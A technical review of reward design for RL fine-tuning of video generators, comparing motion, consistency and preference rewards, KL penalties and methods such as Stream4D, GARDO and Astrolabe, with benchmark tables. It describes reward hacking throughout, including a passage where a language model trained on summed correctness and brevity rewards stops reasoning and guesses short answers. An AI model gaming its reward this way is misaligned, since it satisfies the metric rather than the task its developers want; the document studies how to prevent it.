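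### What happened to the rest of VBench

RVM trains and samples without classifier-free guidance (CFG), which runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. The proper baseline is therefore Wan2.1 without CFG.

| Rewards | Dynamic Degree | VBench Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| TA, MQ and VQ | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| TA, MQ and HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
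| TA, MQ, HPSv3 and motion | 75.00 | 84.13 |

The Dynamic Degree percentages correspond to 39, 2, 4 and 54 videos out of 72. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance.

With HPSv3 but no motion reward, the tuned generator made almost no moving videos but scored 4.4 points higher than the untuned model on VBench's Overall score. A developer who looked only at Overall would have counted the run as a success. Overall gives 80% of its weight to seven dimensions of video quality, and *T2V-Turbo-v2* (2024) explains that one of these, Dynamic Degree, counts half as much as each of the other six. Dynamic Degree therefore makes up about 6% of Overall, so a generator whose videos are all static loses at most 6.2 points compared with one whose videos all move.

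The same arithmetic separates the effect of motion from everything else:

| Change | Overall | Part from Dynamic Degree | Part from the other 15 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned → TA, MQ and VQ | −4.98 | −3.16 | −1.82 |
| Untuned → TA, MQ and HPSv3 | +4.37 | −2.99 | +7.36 |
| Adding the motion reward | +3.74 | +4.27 | −0.53 |

Training on VideoReward alone also lowered the other VBench scores. If the videos had only become more static, their consistency scores should have risen, so the generator probably got worse in other ways as well. With HPSv3, the other dimensions improved a lot, but the movement disappeared.

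Adding the motion reward improved Overall only through Dynamic Degree, the dimension it closely resembles. Changes in the other 15 dimensions together lowered Overall by half a point. That is a small loss for getting 50 more of the 72 videos to move, but these results don't support the paper's broader claim that the motion reward improves overall video quality.

The full mixture raised subject consistency from 91.78 in the untuned model to 98.31, and it also increased motion. This is surprising because the two usually conflict. The generator may have learned to draw moving subjects better, with help from MQ and HPSv3. But the motion reward measures only the fastest 5% of pixels, so a video of a dog standing still in front of breaking waves could receive the full reward while the dog's appearance stays perfectly consistent. Choi and colleagues published sample frames but no human ratings of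 the videos, so it is unclear how often the intended subject moved.

The temporal flickering score also suggests unwanted movement. This score, which covers scenes meant to be static, fell from 98.95 to 97.25, the lowest of the ten models and settings in the paper's full VBench comparison. The motion reward favors movement even when the prompt describes a still scene, and only TA can counteract this.

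Most people run Wan2.1 with CFG, which makes it a stronger baseline. With CFG, the untuned model scored 65.28 on Dynamic Degree and 83.10 on Overall. The full mixture produced seven more moving videos out of 72 than this baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why MQ failed here and may have worked for LongCat-Video

MQ mostly rewards clean movement, and a still clip has few motion faults. In video editing, Li and colleagues found that a motion-quality score agreed with most human raters in only 23% of tests that slowed, froze or faked the motion. MQ may therefore have scored still clips higher in RVM's experiments too. Or it may have scored the moving clips higher but had too little influence on the total. Choi and colleagues do not report MQ for the two runs that lost their motion, so either explanation is possible.

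How hard the algorithm optimizes also matters, because a flawed reward does little damage if the generator barely learns from it. In the TaRoS experiments, training the same Wan model on VideoReward with DanceGRPO did not reduce its Dynamic Degree, but it raised MQ by only about 0.01, whereas RVM's full mixture raised MQ by 1.5. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

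RVM's results seem to contradict Meituan's claim that LongCat-Video's motion-quality reward counteracts HPSv3's bias toward still videos. The mixture that scored 5.56 combined the same four kinds of reward as LongCat-Video (TA, MQ and two versions of HPSv3), but the two systems differ in many other ways.

| | RVM with TA, MQ and HPSv3 | LongCat-Video |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-quality model | Public VideoReward | VideoReward retrained on private annotations |
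| Its input | Color video | Grayscale video |
| Combining the rewards | Weighted sum of raw scores, then normalized | Each reward normalized, then added with equal weights |
| Limit on drift | No anchor by default | KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0003 |
| CFG during training | None | Scale of 4 |
| Algorithm | RVM | GRPO |
| Generator | Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | LongCat-Video, 13.6 billion parameters |

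No experiment tests these differences separately. The retrained motion model and the KL penalty are both plausible explanations. CFG could also have helped, although its effect on motion varies. It raised Wan2.1's Dynamic Degree by 11 points but lowered that of the image-to-video generator SkyReels by 17.

There may also be nothing to explain, because Meituan never showed that LongCat-Video kept its motion. The public benchmark in its report, VBench 2.0, doesn't include Dynamic Degree. RVM's results therefore don't refute Meituan's claim about its own reward model, but they show that a developer can't take the public VideoReward, add HPSv3 and rely on MQ to keep the videos moving.

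### Adding an anchor

Choi and colleagues also compared three versions of RVM's anchor term, all with the motion reward: no anchor, an anchor to the pretrained model's ordinary velocity, and an anchor to its velocity with CFG. The tuned model never used CFG itself; the third anchor only pulled its prediction toward the pretrained model's CFG velocity.

The CFG anchor mainly improved how well videos matched the prompt. VBench's semantic score, which covers objects, colors, actions and similar requests, was 78.88 with the CFG anchor, 76.18 with the ordinary anchor and 76.29 without one. This makes sense because CFG raises the untuned model's semantic score from 65.73 to 80.64, and the anchor passes on part of that gain. The overall score was slightly higher without an anchor (84.37) than with the CFG anchor (84.17). The 84.37 comes from a different run than the 84.13 in the comparison of mixtures.

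The comparison of the two anchors doesn't isolate the effect of anchor type, because the CFG anchor was also ten times as strong, with $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.001. Both values are small compared with the reward weight of 1 for a video one standard deviation above its group's average, so these anchors can do little to counter a strong reward signal.

The full VBench results suggest that the anchor also calmed the videos a little:

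| Wan2.1-1.3B | Untuned, no CFG | Untuned, CFG | RVM, no anchor | RVM, CFG anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Degree | 54.17 | 65.28 | 75.00 | 70.83 |
| Subject consistency | 91.78 | 95.02 | 98.31 | 97.85 |
| Background consistency | 95.14 | 97.72 | 96.22 | 96.79 |
| Temporal flickering | 98.95 | 99.54 | 97.25 | 98.26 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.48 | 98.27 | 98.44 | 98.22 |
| Imaging quality | 54.75 | 62.97 | 72.02 | 69.16 |

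With the CFG anchor, three fewer videos out of 72 counted as dynamic, and the flickering score recovered by a point. The two RVM runs also differed in training data and reward scaling, so the anchor may not have caused these changes.

Choi and colleagues did not report the most useful experiment, a run with an anchor to the pretrained model but no motion reward. We therefore can't tell from their results whether staying close to that model would have prevented the drop to 5.56.

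### Image-to-video results

In image-to-video generation, the model continues a given first frame. It is especially prone to producing still video, because repeating that frame keeps everything consistent with it. Choi and colleagues tested RVM on SkyReels-V1 at a reduced resolution of 640 by 400 pixels, with a different motion reward that favors only amounts of movement within a set range.

The band version starts from the same $m_k$ but subtracts the median flow of the whole frame, then averages over the eight pairs. The subtraction removes most of a steady camera pan, which moves all pixels about equally. The reward is zero up to 3 pixels, rises to 1 at 5 pixels and falls back to zero at 8, so frantic movement earns nothing. A clip that averages 4 or 6.5 pixels earns 0.5.

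This version has flaws too, because it can miss a subject's movement. If a dog fills most of the frame, the median is the dog's own movement, so the formula subtracts it. If the camera follows a running dog, the background moves evenly and the dog stays in place, so little movement remains except in the legs.

The comparison includes two related algorithms trained with the same rewards as RVM. Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) makes the same update as RVM with an anchor to the frozen pretrained model and $\beta = 1$. DiffusionNFT anchors to a moving average of the model's recent versions. The image match column gives VBench's combined score for following the input image and the requested camera movement.

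| SkyReels-V1, 640 × 400 | Dynamic Degree | Subject consistency | Image match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no CFG | 64.63 | 86.17 | 87.79 | 81.68 |
| Untuned, CFG | 47.97 | 87.85 | 88.87 | 82.12 |
| Flow-GRPO | 41.46 | 79.63 | 86.00 | 77.97 |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.56 | 94.96 | 93.18 | 86.16 |
| RAM | 51.22 | 95.29 | 93.49 | **86.61** |
| RVM | **72.36** | 93.27 | 92.26 | 86.27 |

RVM was the only method that raised Dynamic Degree above the untuned model's, but RAM had the highest Overall score. RAM's videos moved less than RVM's but were more consistent with the input image and from frame to frame, so which model is better depends on how much a user values movement. With the weights in the VBench leaderboard's code on Hugging Face, RVM's lead in Dynamic Degree adds about 1.0 point to its Overall score. RAM still scored 0.3 points higher overall, so its combined lead on the other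 dimensions was about 1.3 points.

RAM and DiffusionNFT both lost motion even though they used the motion reward and an anchor. RAM's anchor pulled it toward a model that scored 64.63, so the rewards must have caused the drop to 51.22, and the motion term was too weak to prevent it. An optical-flow reward also failed to stop the decline in one of the experiments that used training videos as an anchor.

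RVM did less well on motion when Choi and colleagues tuned SkyReels at its native resolution of 960 by 544 pixels. They halved the weight on MQ and normalized each reward before adding them, which is closer to LongCat-Video's method. Compared with the untuned model with CFG, Overall rose from 84.12 to 87.58 and Dynamic Degree rose from 38.62 to 49.19. But RVM trains and samples without CFG, and the untuned model scored 54.10 on Dynamic Degree that way, so tuning reduced it by about 5 points.

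The band could be partly responsible. Its limits are fixed in pixels, while VBench's threshold grows with the frame, from 9.4 pixels at the lower resolution to 12.75 at the higher one. If Choi and colleagues kept the same limits at the higher resolution, the reward encouraged slower movement relative to the frame size.

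## Consistency rewards with a motion condition in Stream4D

A reward for consistency between frames gives its highest score to a clip that doesn't move. In November 2026, Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in video editing. They made three altered copies of each of 120 edited clips, keeping the original length. One copy keeps every second frame and shows it twice, one keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and one repeats the opening frame throughout. The table gives average scores. The consistency score compares neighboring frames using features from DINO, an image-recognition network.

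| | Original | Every 2nd frame | Every 4th frame | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO consistency | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| VideoReward, MQ | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| VideoReward, TA | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 |

Li and colleagues also tested a composite reward that combines consistency over time with how well the edit follows the instruction and how well it preserves the source video. One of the altered copies got the highest composite score in 97% of cases, compared with the 75% expected from a random choice among the four versions. Without the consistency term, an altered copy scored highest in 62% of cases, so the other two terms slightly favored the original. Human raters preferred the original to even the mildest slowdown in 96% of votes.

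Fine-tuning the editing model UniVideo on the composite reward reduced motion by 28% overall and by 61% in clips that had real motion before tuning, while the measured fit to the instruction improved. Judging by the reported significance test, the 61% probably comes from only six clips. With CogVideoX-2b, the same reward increased motion by 19% across eight clips. A reward that prefers frozen clips can therefore reduce motion, but whether it does also depends on the generator.

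### Stream4D's three rewards

Ban, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a motion condition to a consistency reward in *Stream4D*. They tuned Self-Forcing and Causal-Forcing, with clips of about 5 seconds, and LongLive, with clips of about 10 seconds. All three generators make video in chunks, with each chunk continuing from the ones before it. They freeze easily because if the first chunks are still, later ones can continue the same picture.

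Two earlier methods, World-R1 and VideoGPA, reward a video when a rigid 3D model of the scene can reproduce its frames. A rigid model can't reproduce a running dog's movement, so the movement counts as an error. Stream4D instead uses a 4D model, which is a 3D scene whose parts can move over time.

To compute the reconstruction reward, one network estimates the camera's position in 26 frames of the clip, and another builds the moving scene. Stream4D then renders that scene from the same camera positions and compares the result with the original frames:

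$$R_{\text{recon}} = 1 - \text{average perceptual difference}$$

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. A dog that runs and keeps its shape can score well, while a dog that melts into the sand can't. Still clips remain slightly easier to reconstruct, though. Among the untuned Self-Forcing model's videos, the rank correlation between motion and reconstruction quality was −0.27.

A perceptual reward, the image preference model HPSv2, scores the look of the frames. The motion reward multiplies three factors:

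$$R_{\text{mot}} = g(m)\cdot \text{smooth}\cdot \text{rigid}$$

Here $m$ is the average 3D speed of the fastest 20% of points in the clip. Smoothness falls when points change speed or direction abruptly from frame to frame. Rigidity falls when neighboring points move very differently, as when a body tears or melts. Both equal 1 in a clip with no motion.

The factor $g$ is a gate with a target amount of motion:

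$$g(m) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-0.020)^2}{2\cdot 0.010^2}\right)$$

The target, 0.020, is the median amount of motion in the untuned generator's videos. The gate is 1 at the target, 0.61 at half or one and a half times the target, and 0.14 at zero or twice the target. It therefore discourages frantic movement as well as stillness, whereas the optical-flow reward that Choi and colleagues used for Wan2.1 never falls as motion increases. However, the target is the same regardless of how much motion the prompt describes.

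Stream4D normalizes the three rewards separately, as GDPO does, and adds them with different weights for each generator.

| Generator | Reconstruction | Motion | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Causal-Forcing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| LongLive | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

### Products, gates and sums

The next table shows why multiplying the factors in the motion reward matters. The smoothness and rigidity scores for the two moving clips are invented.

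| Clip | Gate | Smoothness | Rigidity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog stands still | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.14** | 0.14 |
| Dog runs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.10 | **0.30** |
| Dog jitters and tears apart | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.04 |

With the sum, the still dog ranks first because its perfect smoothness and rigidity make up for its lack of motion. With the product, the gate scales down the other terms, so a motionless clip can't score above 0.14, however steady it is. The product also keeps the jittering dog's score low, even though it moves the right amount.

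This protection applies only inside the motion reward, because Stream4D adds that reward to the other two. Suppose a group has only two clips, a still one that reconstructs better and a moving one with a higher motion reward. With Self-Forcing's weights, the two normalized rewards cancel, so the clip with the higher perceptual reward ranks first. With Causal-Forcing's weights, the still clip ranks first unless the moving one also looks better. Real groups have 24 clips, and the still ones don't always reconstruct best, but high consistency can compensate for a lack of motion.

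Language models provide a cleaner comparison of sums and gates. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using under 200 tokens. Short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones. Their gate gives no reward for a wrong answer, half the reward for a correct long answer and the full reward for a correct short one. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B got at least one of four attempts right.

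| Reward | Success in four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Sum, equal weights | 22% | 9 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 / 0.1 | 21% | 9 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 22% | 9 |
| Gate | 58% | 175 |

When trained on the sum of the rewards, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. Reducing the weight on brevity didn't help because, in any group without a correct answer, GRPO's normalization cancels the change. Normalizing each reward separately, as Stream4D does, also led to guessing.

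Using the smaller of the two rewards failed, and a plain product would have failed too, because the two methods give the same result when each reward is either 0 or 1. Both give no reward for a correct long answer, which probably left lucky short guesses as the easiest way to get any reward. The gate avoids this by still rewarding the harder goal when the easier one is not met. Stream4D also multiplies its factors, but they are graded, so a running dog with imperfect rigidity gets part of the reward.

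A gate can also be too strict. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends gates over adjusted weights but warns that a model learns nothing if the gate stays closed on nearly every sample. Stream4D's gate opens gradually, rising from 0.14 with no motion to 0.32 at a quarter of the target motion, so even a small movement is rewarded.

Reward weights may become more useful once a gate is in place. When Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct, lowering the weight on the length reward steadily increased the share of long answers.

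In their editing study, Li and colleagues tested adding a motion score to a reward. The base reward alone picked an altered copy in 51% of cases. Adding a score for how faithfully the edit followed the source's motion reduced this to 31%. The rate fell to zero only with a reward model that was given the differences between frames and retrained to reject both slowed and fake motion.

### What happened without the full motion reward

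Ban and colleagues trained each generator with several versions of the motion reward. For 500 prompts that call for a lot of movement, the vision-language model Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the tuned model's video with the untuned model's. The motion score is 1 if the tuned video keeps the movement, 0.5 if it loses some and 0 if it loses most. The win rate is how often the tuned video was more consistent without losing motion, with ties counting as half and a frozen video always losing. PSNR, in decibels, measures how closely the 4D reconstruction matches the frames, and higher is better.

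| Motion reward (motion score / win rate / PSNR) | Self-Forcing | Causal-Forcing | LongLive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 0.83 / 82% / 20.3 | 0.77 / 74% / 21.0 | 0.71 / 74% / 24.2 |
| None | 0.34 / 31% / 24.4 | 0.45 / 22% / 24.2 | 0.42 / 45% / 22.8 |
| Gate alone | 0.80 / 76% / 23.1 | 0.62 / 58% / 21.7 | 0.98 / 64% / 20.0 |
| Smoothness × rigidity, no gate | 0.41 / 36% / 23.4 | 0.40 / 31% / 23.1 | 0.70 / 74% / 23.4 |
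| Gate, smoothness and rigidity added | 0.75 / 76% / 21.5 | 0.53 / 44% / 21.7 | 1.00 / 31% / 16.7 |

Without a motion reward, the videos from all three generators lost much of their movement, even though a 4D reconstruction can represent moving objects. The gate alone kept most of the motion on Self-Forcing and nearly all of it on LongLive, but its win rates were lower than the full product's. On LongLive it also hurt general quality. The tuned video had the higher overall VideoReward score in 50% of comparisons, compared with 84% for the full product.

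Adding the three factors worked almost as well as multiplying them on Self-Forcing but lost more motion on Causal-Forcing. On LongLive, adding them produced plenty of movement but poor consistency. That makes sense, because a sum also lets the right amount of motion make up for jitter.

Removing the gate made a difference on two of the three generators but changed almost nothing on LongLive, even though the smoothness and rigidity rewards alone should favor a still clip. Ban and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

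With Self-Forcing, raising the gate's target increased the motion score from 0.52 at a target of 0.010 to 0.83 at 0.020 and 0.92 at 0.030. The win rate was highest at 0.020, at 82%, compared with 45% at 0.010 and 74% at 0.030. A developer can therefore use the target to set how much the videos move, which is harder to do with a weight.

Even the full product lost some motion, since it scored below 1, the value at which every video keeps its movement. In a blinded test on LongLive with 50 comparisons per pairing, human raters chose Stream4D over the untuned model 60% of the time overall but only 43% of the time for natural motion. Gemini favored Stream4D's motion in 63% of the same comparisons, so Gemini's motion scores may be somewhat too high. The raters preferred Stream4D's motion to that of World-R1 (72%) and VideoGPA (87%), both of which Ban and colleagues had retrained for LongLive.

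The rigid 3D rewards didn't always freeze the video. On Self-Forcing, World-R1 kept as much motion as Stream4D (0.83), but on LongLive it kept less (0.50 against 0.71). When Ban and colleagues used random prompts on LongLive, VideoGPA lost nearly all its motion (0.14). VideoReward still scored VideoGPA's videos above the untuned model's in 67% of comparisons. This fits the frame-freezing test, in which VideoReward's MQ score rose as the clips froze.

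### The trade-off between motion and reconstruction

Ban and colleagues plotted every variant by its motion and its PSNR. The curve runs from nearly static videos that reconstruct very well to videos with a lot of motion that reconstruct poorly. Each point required its own training run, unlike the points on Pareto fronts that developers can trace by merging models.

On Self-Forcing, adding the gate alone raises motion from 0.34 to 0.80 and lowers PSNR by just 1.3 dB. Using the full product raises motion by only another 0.04 and lowers PSNR by a further 2.7 dB. Replacing the gate with a reward that simply grows with $m$ raises motion to 0.92, but PSNR falls to 18.5. Without the reconstruction reward, motion reaches 0.98 and PSNR drops to 14.0, below the untuned model's 16.9.

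The full recipe isn't clearly the best for Self-Forcing. Dropping the perceptual reward left motion at 0.83 and raised PSNR to 22.4, with almost the same win rate. But on Causal-Forcing, dropping it reduced motion from 0.77 to 0.59, perhaps because reconstruction then had two thirds of the weight. On LongLive, the full recipe had the highest PSNR of all the variants, and removing the motion reward lowered both motion and PSNR, so more motion doesn't always make a video harder to reconstruct.

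PSNR partly reflects the training reward, because both use the same 4D reconstruction network. With a different network, tuning still improved PSNR on all three generators, but by 1.0, 2.2 and 4.6 decibels instead of 3.5, 5.5 and 6.8.

### WorldAlign's penalty for a still camera

For image-to-video generators, *WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) instead tracks the moving subjects and leaves them out of the consistency check. A geometry network builds a 3D model of the background and projects it back into each frame, and the reward falls as the mismatch grows. A running dog no longer counts as an error, but the generator can still reduce the mismatch by not moving the camera.

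To prevent this, WorldAlign adds a penalty for too little camera motion:

$$R_{\text{cam}} = -\max(0,\ 0.01 - m_{\text{cam}})$$

where $m_{\text{cam}}$ adds the camera's average shift and average rotation between sampled frames. A clip at 0.004 gets −0.006, and any clip at or above 0.01 gets zero. The penalty therefore sets a minimum and gives no reward for extra movement. It is still one term in a sum, though, with the same weight as the other two after normalization.

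For the third term, which covers the subjects, a vision-language model answers yes/no questions written for each prompt, such as whether a bear moves its body rather than only appearing to move because of the camera. The table shows the effect of adding the terms one at a time to Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, tested on 100 videos. "Subject moves" is the share of videos in which the vision-language model detected the subject's intended movement.

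| Rewards | Background error | Dynamic Degree | Subject moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0.040 | 63% | 63% |
| Background consistency | 0.022 | 42% | 55% |
| + camera penalty | 0.026 | 70% | 64% |
| + subject questions | 0.026 | 72% | 85% |
| Consistency of the whole frame | 0.022 | 24% | 18% |
| + camera penalty | 0.027 | 64% | 22% |
| + subject questions | 0.029 | 69% | 55% |

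The camera penalty restored Dynamic Degree in both versions while keeping much of the gain in consistency. When the consistency check included the subjects, however, the camera moved but only 22% of subjects did. Dynamic Degree still rose from 24% to 64%, slightly above the untuned model, so a developer who checked only that metric would have missed the frozen subjects. The subject questions helped, but the consistency reward still penalized moving subjects.

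### Local and global consistency

In another October 2026 study, *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026) suggest that the time span of a consistency reward also matters. They tuned Wan2.1-1.3B on driving videos and tracked every vehicle for as long as it stayed visible. Their local reward penalizes sudden changes, such as a car vanishing, and small differences between neighboring frames. Their global reward compares each vehicle with its own first appearances and penalizes both the average and the largest difference.

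| Reward | Dynamic Degree | Vehicles with a sudden fault | Change between neighboring frames | Average drift from first appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 92% | 25.6% | 0.106 | 0.239 |
| Local only | 85% | 24.4% | 0.087 | 0.211 |
| Global only | 91% | 26.9% | 0.097 | 0.226 |
| Local and global | 92% | 22.2% | 0.088 | 0.213 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop to 85% as the generator slowing down its videos. Slower movement makes neighboring frames more alike, which directly raises the local reward. With both rewards, the generator kept its Dynamic Degree and had the fewest sudden faults. Its other consistency scores were almost as good as with the local reward alone.

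The combined reward has no motion term, so a video of a parked car that never changes would satisfy both halves. The global half probably helps by reducing the weight on similarity between neighboring frames, not by rewarding movement. The drop from 92% to 85% is only seven videos out of 100 and could be partly due to chance.

The combined reward gives a fixed −10 to any video with no trackable vehicle, because a generator could otherwise avoid every consistency error by leaving out the vehicles. It has no similar rule for videos in which the vehicles barely move. Dynamic Degree might not reveal that problem either, because the camera moves in driving footage.

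## Penalties for leaving the original model in GARDO and Astrolabe

A developer can also leave the rewards unchanged and limit how far training moves the generator from the original model. The usual method is a KL penalty, which in a flow-matching model is computed by comparing the velocities the two models predict.

### The penalty as a difference between velocities

GRPO's sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so the next latent follows a normal distribution. The tuned and reference models share that distribution's variance, $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$, where $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of added noise and $\Delta t$ is the step size. Only their means differ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. A difference in velocity moves the mean by $c_t\,\Delta t$ times that difference, where $c_t =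 1+\sigma_t^2(1-t)/2t$, so

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{c_t^2\,\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}\;\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

*LaDi-RL* (2026), a paper on reasoning with latent diffusion, gives an equivalent formula, which Meituan also uses for LongCat-Video.

Suppose the reference model predicts a velocity of −1.0 for one number in the latent and the tuned model predicts −1.2. With $t=0.5$, $\sigma_t=1$ and $\Delta t=0.1$, the two means are 0.03 apart and the penalty is 0.0045. Doubling the gap between the velocities would quadruple the penalty.

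The formula penalizes equally large changes in velocity equally, whatever their effect on the video. A change that slows the dog's legs gets the same penalty as an equally large one that alters the color of its fur. Methods that sample without added noise have no step probabilities to compare, so they usually keep the squared difference and drop the factor in front of it.

### IPRO's penalty on video

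Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on video in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*. Their method, IPRO, trains image-to-video generators to keep a person's face recognizable. The reward is the similarity between generated and real faces, as measured by ArcFace, a face-recognition network. IPRO sends the gradient of this reward back through the last four of eight sampling steps and penalizes the velocity difference at those steps.

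A face reward can cause a local form of motion collapse, because the easiest way to keep a face similar to the input image is to freeze its expression. To avoid this, IPRO compares each generated frame with all the faces in a real video of the person, which show several angles and expressions.

During training, the KL divergence stayed low and steady with the penalty but rose quickly and erratically without it. Shen and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which videos had unnaturally rigid faces. The table gives results for the Wan2.2-A14B generator.

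| KL weight divided by reward weight | Face similarity | Videos with rigid faces |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.578 | 7% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.754 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 52% |
| 10 (IPRO's choice) | 0.694 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 9% |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 reduced similarity only slightly and removed most of the rigid faces. When Shen and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the comparison with many real faces, 52% of videos had rigid faces, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement. The runs also ended at different levels of similarity, and an unpenalized run stopped at 0.694 might have had few rigid faces too.

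The full method barely changed overall motion. Dynamic Degree went from 19.45 to 19.17 on Wan2.2-A14B, from 27.79 to 27.26 on the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, and from 8.93 to 8.31 on an in-house model. Subject consistency and motion smoothness rose slightly on all three. Shen and colleagues give no Dynamic Degree for the run without a penalty, so the penalty may have played no part in preserving motion. Another likely reason motion changed so little is that IPRO trains only the late steps, which fill in detail after the movement has taken shape. On Wan2.2-A14B, it trains only the separate network that handles low noise.

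### GARDO penalizes only suspect images

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the ordinary penalty for two reasons. The penalty holds back good samples as well as bad ones, and its frozen reference becomes outdated. As the tuned model improves, it moves away from the reference until the penalty outweighs the reward and learning stalls.

Both complaints follow from the exact solution of the KL objective. For two samples $x_1$ and $x_2$, the optimal model's probabilities have the ratio

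$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward ranks the two samples correctly, there is no hacking to prevent and the penalty only slows learning. The reference model matters even when the rewards are equal. Suppose a pretrained video generator makes 100 videos of a still dog for every one of a running dog. If both earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps that ratio. To make them equally common, the running dog's reward would have to be higher by $\beta\ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$.

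GARDO, which He and colleagues tested only on images, looks for samples whose reward is probably wrong. It trains on one reward and uses two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward, as a check. For each image it computes

$$U(x) = w(x) - \tfrac12\big(w_1(x)+w_2(x)\big)$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on the trained reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the trained reward but only 20% and 30% on the others gets 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest $U$. It raises that share by a tenth when the average disagreement exceeds its recent range and lowers it by a tenth when the average falls below that range.

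He and colleagues explain that 10% is enough because only images with a misleading reward need restraint. Selecting images by $U$ probably helps too, because an image can get a high $U$ only if the trained reward ranks it near the top, and GRPO reinforces those images most. All images also depend on the same network weights, so holding the velocities in place on a few hacked images should restrain others hacked in the same way.

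GARDO keeps its reference model current by replacing it with a copy of the tuned model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates without a reset. The penalty then restarts from zero, so it limits how fast the model drifts but not how far it drifts over a long run.

GARDO tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in separate runs, one to write legible text and one to place the right objects. HPSv3 was not used in training, so a drop in its score suggests reward hacking. Diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ. Both GRPO runs in the table skip the division by the group's standard deviation, and skipping it slightly reduced hacking by itself.

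| Accuracy / HPSv3 / diversity | Text | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.58 / 9.70 / 21.8 | 0.63 / 9.70 / 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.92 / 8.32 / 19.4 | 0.94 / 6.91 / 15.9 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.86 / 9.89 / 21.3 | 0.81 / 10.17 / 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.91 / 9.22 / 19.9 | 0.95 / 8.61 / 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 / 9.75 / 21.6 | 0.95 / 9.27 / 25.0 |

With the same number of updates, GARDO matched the accuracy of the unpenalized runs while lowering HPSv3 scores much less. On the object task, its HPSv3 score was still below the untuned model's, so some reward hacking remained. Part of the gain comes from a bonus for good images that differ from the rest of their group. No run separates the effect of the selective penalty from that of the resets, so it is unclear whether penalizing 10% of samples would be enough with a frozen reference.

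A counting test supports the complaint about outdated references. He et al. trained the model on pictures of one to nine objects, then asked it for ten. The untuned model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a uniform penalty ($\beta=0.04$) raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and training with GARDO to 38%.

A reference that moves too quickly also causes problems. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator against a moving average of its recent versions. When that average followed the model quickly, the model learned to render legible text faster, but its distance from the original model became unstable. The images became plain words on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the text reward.

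Zhu and colleagues slowed the moving reference and added a penalty for deviating from the original model sampled with classifier-free guidance (CFG). They multiplied this penalty by the image's reward, so it is weighted nine times as heavily for an image that scores 0.9 as for one that scores 0.1. The resulting model placed objects correctly 93% of the time. It scored 0.284 on HPSv2.1, an older human-preference model, slightly above the untuned model's 0.279.

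### Astrolabe applies the idea to video

GARDO leaves video for future work because it needs extra reward models, which take a lot of compute to run on video. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Astrolabe*, avoid most of that compute by checking the training rewards against one another. They tuned Self-Forcing, Causal-Forcing and LongLive, the same three chunk-by-chunk generators used in Stream4D.

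Astrolabe's rewards resemble LongCat-Video's. It scores visual quality with HPSv3 on the best 30% of frames, motion quality with VideoReward on grayscale video, and text alignment with VideoReward on color video. Zhang and colleagues use the public VideoReward, whereas Meituan retrained it for LongCat-Video.

For each prompt, the generator makes 24 versions of the next chunk. Astrolabe converts each version's advantage into a number $\tilde r$ from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an average clip, and minimizes

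$$L = \tilde r\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-\tilde r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta)-v\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the clip's own velocity and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a moving average of recent models. If $v=-1.2$ and $v_{\text{old}}=-1.0$, the loss is lowest when the model predicts −1.2 for the best possible clip, −1.0 for an average one and −0.8 for the worst. This limits each update even without a KL penalty, whereas RVM's loss sets no such limit for a below-average clip unless an anchor is added.

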